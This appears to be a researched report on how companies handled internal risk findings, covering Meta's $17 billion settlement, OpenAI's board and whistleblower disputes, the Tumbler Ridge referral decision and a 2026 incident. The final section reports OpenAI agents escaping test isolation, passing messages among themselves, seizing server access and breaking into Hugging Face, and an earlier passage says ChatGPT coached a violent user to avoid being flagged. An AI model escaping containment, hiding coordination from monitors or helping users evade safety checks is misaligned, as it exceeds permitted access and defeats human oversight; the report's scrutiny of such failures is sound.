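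Meta settled the case on 26 August, before jurors decided what this evidence proved. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, about a twelfth of its 2025 revenue, while continuing to deny the allegations. The settlement covers 51 attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, and Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, according to *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026). Meta will pay roughly 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, according to *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion.

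### Does disclosure discourage research?

A general counsel reading those sums might conclude that the company should not have done the research, since a company that never surveys teenage girls about their bodies has no findings to leak. The Chamber's brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, and Meta's change of policy soon after Haugen's disclosures suggests that it reached a similar conclusion.

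The evidence that Meta later did less research is weaker. Meta's figure of nearly 180 approved studies is evidence against a general cutback, but it omits the proposals that lawyers turned down and the questions that researchers dropped. A proper test would compare the proposals from before and after autumn 2021, with the reasons for each refusal. Meta holds those records and might claim privilege over some of them.

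Fear of leaks can't fully explain the decision either, since Mercury stopped a year before Haugen came forward. The employee who raised the tobacco comparison was already worried that the results would leak, but Meta's dislike of the findings was also a reason to stop, and a simpler one. Other companies face the same temptation, and OpenAI staff have complained of similar caution over the company's economic research.

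Ignorance protects a company only partly, because it can also be liable in negligence for harms it should have known about, and a jury may think badly of a firm that avoided finding out. Stopping research also deprives product teams of information they need. Still, a lawyer can point to the exact document that would hurt the company in court, whereas the harm from not knowing is spread over many users and years. Unless companies are required to measure harm, the lawyer's argument against research will often win.

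Keeping internal research secret would remove a company's incentive to stop doing it, but parents and legislators would then have only the company's public account. A better remedy is to require companies to measure harm, as pesticide makers already must, so that they gain nothing by avoiding the research.

According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026), the settlement requires Meta to give an independent auditor wide access to information and let the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor will also assess how well the new safety features work. Meta may not make misleading statements about those features, though it could comply by saying less. None of the announced terms requires Meta to repeat an experiment like Mercury with a better design and publish the result.

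## OpenAI from 2022 to 2025: its board, its exit agreements and its economic research

The case against Meta rests largely on the company's own studies. Former directors and employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have mostly complained about what the company didn't tell them or wouldn't let them say. Their complaints concern what its board, regulators, the public and economic policymakers were told.

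OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors but needed managers to keep the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

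### How the directors heard about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who was then on its board, said in a 2024 podcast that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition, which jurors saw in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal.

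Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her word alone would count for less because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree.

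OpenAI answered that the launch had been a minor event. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left it, wrote in 2024 that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project. Its model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. This may well explain why Sam Altman, the chief executive, didn't think to tell the directors, but it doesn't answer Toner's broader complaint that she had got used to hearing about things late.

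No former director has described a risk assessment of ChatGPT that managers held back. Managers did not notify the directors of the decision to launch it, which is closest to non-escalation, since there is no evidence that anyone ordered the launch kept from them. The directors could have required managers to notify them before each release. A Delaware judge faulted Boeing's directors for having no such system for safety, and OpenAI's directors bear some responsibility for lacking one.

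### Models that went around the safety panel

In the same podcast, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. One of these was the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review models before release. It was separate from the board of directors.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft began in India, in its Bing search engine, before the panel had reviewed the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that matches people in every subject.) When a former OpenAI researcher described the test publicly in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used an OpenAI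 model, then acknowledged that a small trial had included an early version of GPT-4.

So the test took place before the review. If managers knew this and didn't tell the directors, that was non-escalation, and it was more serious than the ChatGPT case because a safety rule had failed. The directors could not judge whether the panel worked if nobody told them when a model had bypassed it.

In a second episode, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel, according to her testimony. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, made a similar accusation in a 2023 memo to fellow directors. The accusation involved GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, and the views of Jason Kwon, a senior executive whom Murati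 had consulted. Sutskever conceded in a 2025 deposition that he had relied on Murati, had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

The accusation therefore depends mainly on Murati's account. She heard Altman's statement herself, but only the lawyers could say what advice they had given. Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyer had described the events correctly, so his opinion doesn't help establish what happened.

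### Sutskever's memo

Toner and McCauley learned much of what they later complained about because Sutskever bypassed Altman. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had prepared a 52-page memo at the request of the board's independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

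Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a self-deleting email, because he feared a leak. He left out Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He also testified that he had considered replacing Altman as chief executive for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

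OpenAI's directors heard the accusations against Altman because Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the board with them. Secrecy helped his memo reach them, but it also meant that Altman had no chance to answer it. Sutskever had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them. He had not checked the accusations with several of the people they involved, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

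The directors also had their own dispute with Altman. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her.

On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Many employees threatened to leave, Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley resigned. If the directors had spent a few weeks interviewing the people mentioned in the memo, they could have either published specific findings or learned that some of the accusations were weak.

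### The law firm's review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that, based on this work, the board had "full confidence" in Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the report, according to OODA Loop (2024). Taylor, the new chair, said the firm had found a breakdown of trust and concluded that the old board had acted in good faith. He also said the old board's concerns had not been about product safety or security, the company's finances, or its statements to customers and business partners.

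Taylor's last point is narrower than it sounds. Toner and McCauley said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and they depended on him for an account of the safety processes, among other things. They did not say that a particular model was dangerous. The summary also leaves open whether he made false statements to the directors. Withholding the full report wasn't suppression, because the directors who commissioned it had it and nobody else had an obvious right to it. But outsiders know the findings of this lengthy investigation into the company's candour only from the company's own summary.

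Several of those involved then testified under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and his lawyers used the directors' complaints to attack Altman's honesty. Toner described "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause, that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the directors had no confidence that the information they received let them "make decisions in an informed way". Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). He also doubted that candour was the full reason for his dismissal, because the directors "asked me to come back the next morning" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

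Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost the struggle with Altman, and Altman was defending his job. Sutskever runs a separate AI company but told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion. This gave him a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. No court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. If he knowingly gave them a false account of the safety processes, it was suppression, because a chief executive answers to the board. If he misunderstood the processes or left out details he thought unimportant, it was dilution or non-escalation. The testimony shows persistent distrust among people who worked closely with him, not just one disputed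 conversation, but it doesn't prove that he intended to mislead the board.

### The exit agreements

Regulators and the public often depend on former employees to learn what a company knows. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. According to Futurism, staff who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was worth millions of dollars.

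Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety and governance researcher, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had resigned because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he expected to give up his equity to be free to say so. Another former researcher, Jacob Hilton, said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

Altman apologised in a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

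Documents that Vox obtained make this harder to accept. One letter told departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. Kwon signed it, according to the Vox report quoted by Hasnain. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave the holding company very wide powers over that equity, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". The evidence is stronger against Kwon because his letter stated the condition in one plain sentence, whereas a chief executive can easily sign long incorporation papers without reading every clause.

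OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers later that month. It released former employees from the clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but that matters less than Altman suggested, because Hilton signed believing that it might. The secrecy clause also meant that outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed a contract. Nobody has identified a risk finding that the agreements kept from a regulator, so the agreements don't by themselves fit any of the five categories. But they made it more likely that a finding held back inside the company would stay there after the people who knew about it had left.

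### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that they relied on the commission's Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from hindering a person who wants to report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule.

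Their lawyers' letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, listed four faults in the contracts. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers whose reports lead to penalties. The lawyers had attached the agreements to the complaint, so the SEC could check the wording.

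OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit papers. The lawyers had anticipated the second point. A company that corrects its contracts can still owe a penalty for the years in which people believed the old ones. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR agreed to rewrite it, and in January 2024 the bank J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with clients.

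The rule protects only reports about securities law, so a researcher worried about a dangerous AI model could rely on it only by arguing, for example, that the company had misled investors about the danger. The whistleblowers' lawyers tried to get around this limit by citing a 2023 presidential order that told federal agencies to reduce the risks of AI, but the order did not change the rule.

Senator Charles Grassley took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, about any SEC investigations of the company since 2023, and how many times employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. For each employee request, he also asked what the information was and whether OpenAI had allowed its release. If OpenAI had refused any of them, that would be a clear case of suppression. But Grassley was the senior minority member of the budget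 committee, so he could not compel OpenAI to answer.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, between the Vox reports and the SEC complaint, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Hilton were among the signatories, who argued that AI companies hold much information about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, which leaves employees as one of the few checks on them.

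They asked the companies for four commitments. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and it should not withhold vested equity to punish such criticism. It should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. It should let current and former staff raise these concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. Finally, it should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

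OpenAI had already partly met the first request by changing its exit papers. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed and could be wrong, and a trade secret cannot be recalled once it is public. The signatories presented going public as a last resort, and the anonymous channel in their second request would reduce the need for it. A company that refuses both requests is asking staff to trust managers who may be the subject of the complaint. OpenAI has since published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

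### The economists

In December 2025 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economic research team's negative findings, such as estimates of the jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that at least two employees had left over this change.

One of them was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 and joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites WIRED's sources as saying he wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

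In a Slack reply to staff seen by WIRED, Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. He said that because it puts AI into the world, it should also take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions to the problems it raises.

Kwon's message, the best-documented part of the dispute, confirms that staff had raised the issue and that a senior executive had answered it, so the complaint was overruled. Cunningham's departure and new job are public, but his message is known only through other people. The central claim, that OpenAI held back results because they were unfavourable, rests on the unnamed sources. It would be much stronger if they had named a finished study and the person who stopped it.

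An earlier departure gives the claim some on-the-record support. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness team, left in October 2024 and said that independence would give him more freedom to work on questions affecting the whole industry. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its economic researchers to another part of the company, according to Fortune (2024). These changes could reflect tighter control over what the researchers published or an ordinary reorganisation.

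Forecasts of job losses are very uncertain, so a company may reasonably ask for another round of checks before publishing one. Kwon's argument is a weaker reason for delay. Officials planning retraining or unemployment insurance need the forecast whether or not OpenAI has a solution, and they may need it most when nobody has one.

Economists who leave can continue their research elsewhere, as Cunningham did, but they cannot take OpenAI's records with them. Outside researchers can survey workers and study employment statistics, but only the company can see in detail which tasks people give its models and how quickly that is changing. An unpublished finding based on those records is therefore difficult for anyone else to reproduce.

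Even if the sources are right, this wasn't suppression, just as Meta's silence wasn't before two senators asked for its research. Cunningham's phrase suggests a different problem, selective disclosure. If OpenAI gave policymakers its encouraging results and kept the discouraging ones, it did much the same as Thomas Scully, who chose which of the Medicare actuary's answers Congress would see. Investigators in Scully's case had the actuary's own testimony and the emails. A legislator could start testing the charge against OpenAI by asking the company for a list of its unpublished economic studies, and refusing that request would be suppression.

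## The threat assessment OpenAI did not send to police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI employees read users' conversations when the company's software detects signs that the user may hurt someone. In June 2025 some of these employees wanted OpenAI to call the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided against it. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia.

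### The decision in June 2025

Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described this process in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026).

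The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police. Some of them thought the messages were a sign of real violence to come. But leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

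Lawyers for the victims describe the staff's view more strongly, alleging that OpenAI's investigators thought the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs attribute that recommendation to two employees, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Those two could have made it during a wider debate among a dozen people.

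Mother Jones later reported that Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a "famous real-world mall", according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI says none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That helps the company argue that it could not have foreseen this particular attack, but it is a weaker reason for not calling the police, who could have questioned her about the mall.

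### The day after the attack

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

The British Columbia government complained that OpenAI met with its officials on 11 February without mentioning that it had flagged the killer's account. The next day, OpenAI asked its provincial contact for help reaching the RCMP. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, reported this from the province's statement.

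By then the information could no longer prevent the attack, but it could still help investigators. If OpenAI's representatives knew about the account during the meeting, they withheld something the officials would have wanted to hear. The one-day gap is much easier to excuse if the information was still being passed along inside the company and had not yet reached the representatives.

### What the referral rule asked

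In 2025 OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to Futurism. After the shooting the company described the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of such harm, AJC (2026) reported. O'Leary wrote in a letter that the company has since begun to account for users who don't discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack, which suggests that reviewers previously looked for those details.

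An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly. But the rule worked badly with the company's practice of banning dangerous users immediately. Someone who starts with violent fantasies and later makes plans will lose their account before the planning begins, and the company will see the plans only if it spots a new account.

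OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. On that account, according to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised her how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. So in the months before the attack, when a threat was most likely to look imminent, OpenAI had no current assessment of her to send.

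OpenAI's high threshold for referring users to the police was meant to protect them. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of a meeting in summer 2025, where staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to refer far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The legal team, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed internally, wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI also argued that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

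In its lawsuit, British Columbia answers the privacy argument by pointing out that the privacy policy covering Canadian users in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. A referral would therefore not have broken a promise to Van Rootselaar. But the policy permitted referrals without requiring them, so OpenAI still had to decide how many users to report.

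The Journal describes a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to act out shooting teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of the school and photographs of himself with a gun. Out of caution, OpenAI's leaders did not call the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. Judging only by what he typed and uploaded, his case sounds at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's.

### What a lower threshold would do

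Suppose that in one year OpenAI's software sends 10,000 accounts to human reviewers because of violent content, and ten of those users will later attack someone. Reviewers can't tell which ten, so they can only rank the accounts by how worrying they look. Future attackers tend to rank higher, but some harmless users look just as dangerous.

Suppose also that a strict rule refers three of the ten attackers and 0.2 per cent of the other 9,990 users, a middle rule refers six attackers and 2 per cent of the others, and a loose rule refers nine attackers and 10 per cent.

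| Rule | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Other users referred | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 7 | 20 | 23 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 200 | 206 |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 999 | 1,008 |

These numbers are invented, although the strict rule's total falls within the range of 15 to 30 that OpenAI reportedly referred each year. Moving from the strict rule to the middle one identifies three more attackers but refers 180 more people to police who would have hurt nobody, or 60 for each extra attacker. Moving on to the loose rule identifies another three attackers and refers about 266 more harmless people for each. False referrals grow this fast because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers, so one per cent of the harmless group is 100 people, ten times the number of attackers.

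Identifying an attacker doesn't always prevent the attack. If the police stopped only half of the attackers they heard about, they would visit twice as many harmless people for each attack prevented, 120 by one estimate and more than 500 by the other. Many people would accept 120 needless visits to stop a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 500, especially if some went badly.

The trade-off is less severe if reviewers can rank accounts more accurately. Police can help because they may know of earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house, so a conversation that looks borderline to OpenAI might look urgent to them. If OpenAI keeps such a case to itself, it decides without that information, which is a good reason to prefer something closer to the middle rule.

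### Who overruled the reviewers

In June, OpenAI's leaders considered the reviewers' concern and overruled them. The police, however, never had a chance to reach their own view.

OpenAI did not suppress the assessment in the strict sense, because the police had not asked about Van Rootselaar and had no clear right to see it. Some laws now require AI developers to report safety incidents, but whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about a dangerous user is one of the questions before the court.

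On 2 September 2026, 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued OpenAI. They allege that its global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overrode the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

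Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. He didn't say in the statement who made the final decision.

If the plaintiffs are right, the decision still overruled the threat assessment, but for a reason that had little to do with how dangerous Van Rootselaar was. The Journal's reporting describes lawyers and investigators arguing about privacy across many cases, which supports a less sinister explanation. On the present evidence, the decision was a considered judgement under a badly designed rule. OpenAI has largely conceded that the result was wrong. O'Leary wrote that under the company's newer criteria it would refer the same account to the police.

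O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force, OpenAI could have used them to review accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter.

### The new rule and its first results

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. At their request, the company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It promised to get better at catching banned users who return. In April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, then the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

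OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, sets out the revised rule for notifying police. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health experts advise on hard cases. The risk must still be "imminent and credible", but a user no longer has to spell out a plan. The phrase "we notify law enforcement" replaces the earlier "may refer".

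OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times the rate the Journal reported for 2025. Some of the increase may come from growth in ChatGPT's use, but the company must also have lowered its threshold considerably in practice.

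Nobody outside the company can tell whether this was an improvement, because OpenAI said the referrals were "disrupting violent plots" but did not say how many led to arrests or proved groundless. One case it linked to was that of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which would make it harder to judge what he meant. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. To be useful, the reports would need to give the number of false referrals as well as the total number of referrals.

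OpenAI reports far more cases of child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases between January and June 2026, so volume alone need not stop a company from reporting. But a violent fantasy, unlike an abusive image, usually isn't evidence of a crime in itself.

### The lawsuits and the privacy order

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The plaintiffs include the province, which sued after OpenAI, in Eby's words, walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province wants changes to ChatGPT and money for the emergency response and a new school. Besides the failure to warn, the suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter.

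One plaintiff, a victim's husband, relies on the duty of psychotherapists under California law to protect people their patients threaten. On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers chatbot conversations. The comparison with therapists is weak for most users, because no human at OpenAI reads their messages, but it is stronger for Van Rootselaar, because trained staff read her messages and, if the plaintiffs are right, found the threat credible. A duty that began only once staff had found a threat credible would be narrow, but it might also lead companies to review fewer conversations, just as lawsuits may discourage companies like Meta from studying harm.

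No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent. On 17 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the company's request to move the cases to British Columbia. The province's position may also change. Its government lost an election in the autumn, and in November the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier to continue the province's suit and keep pressing Ottawa to change the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

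OpenAI's conduct since the shooting comes closer to suppression than its decision in June 2025 did. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for the company's policies and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the commissioner's office said OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the documents. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as it is entitled to do. If it wins, the charge of suppression will be much weaker.

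OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed in the California cases, citing the RCMP's investigation and provincial privacy law. On 3 December Corley rejected both arguments, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed limited redactions, including advice on making weapons, and the logs are due to become public on 8 December. Outsiders will then be able to judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025. The reviewers' recommendation and the leaders' reasons for rejecting it are in separate records, which the plaintiffs will probably have to obtain through the lawsuits.

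## Staff warnings at OpenAI before and after its agents broke into other companies' systems, 2026

OpenAI executives turned down the reviewers who wanted to call the Canadian police, and they also turned down staff who had warned about how the company tested its own models. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks without a person directing each step. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services and took over some of OpenAI's own systems.

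### The emails to executives

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, according to its report, which Business Standard carried on 29 September as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

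DT Next's version of the article adds that, according to two employees, staff had raised such concerns for months and the company had brushed their questions aside or acted on them too slowly. Colleagues said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article doesn't name the executives who answered the emails.

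Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development. He didn't deny the exchange in the remarks The New York Times quoted. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the case for believing its report rests on the messages rather than on its neutrality.

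The employees were overruled, since their concern reached people who could have added monitoring and decided against it. Nobody stopped the employees from sending the emails, and no outsider had asked for the emails. Executives often have to refuse requests for more checks, and the employees are not reported to have predicted a break-in. But Nancy Johnson discounted the Medicare actuary's estimate in 2003 because she thought its assumptions were wrong, whereas OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule, which has no bearing on whether the employees were right.

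Better monitoring might well have helped. After the break-in, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the agents' behaviour and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in October that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. Both results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. In September, the company admitted that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet.

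No regulator seems to have had a right to see the emails when the employees sent them. The most relevant law is California's SB 53, which the state's governor signed in September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and share assessments of catastrophic risk. Two employees' complaint about thin monitoring does not fall into any of these categories. If the executives had asked for a formal risk assessment, the state might have had a right to see it, which gives executives an incentive to leave such concerns in emails.

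### Alerts in May, June and July

Staff further down the company also saw warning signs. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

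On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity knocked the server out, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and told the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

According to OpenAI, the agents' message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Responders had already seen in June that the agents were using the server to pass messages, so the finding was not escalated. The Federal Aviation Administration was in a similar position in 2016, when several of its offices each held part of the information about Boeing's flight software. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

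The two failures probably made each other worse. An executive weighing a release date against a general complaint about monitoring would have found the complaint much harder to dismiss if it had cited a recent escape. But the employees may have written before any escape happened, since the New York Times dates their emails only to "months before" the break-in.

Outsiders who reported security flaws got a similar response at first. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

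### Who learned of the break-in, and when

Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had accessed some of the company's internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe.

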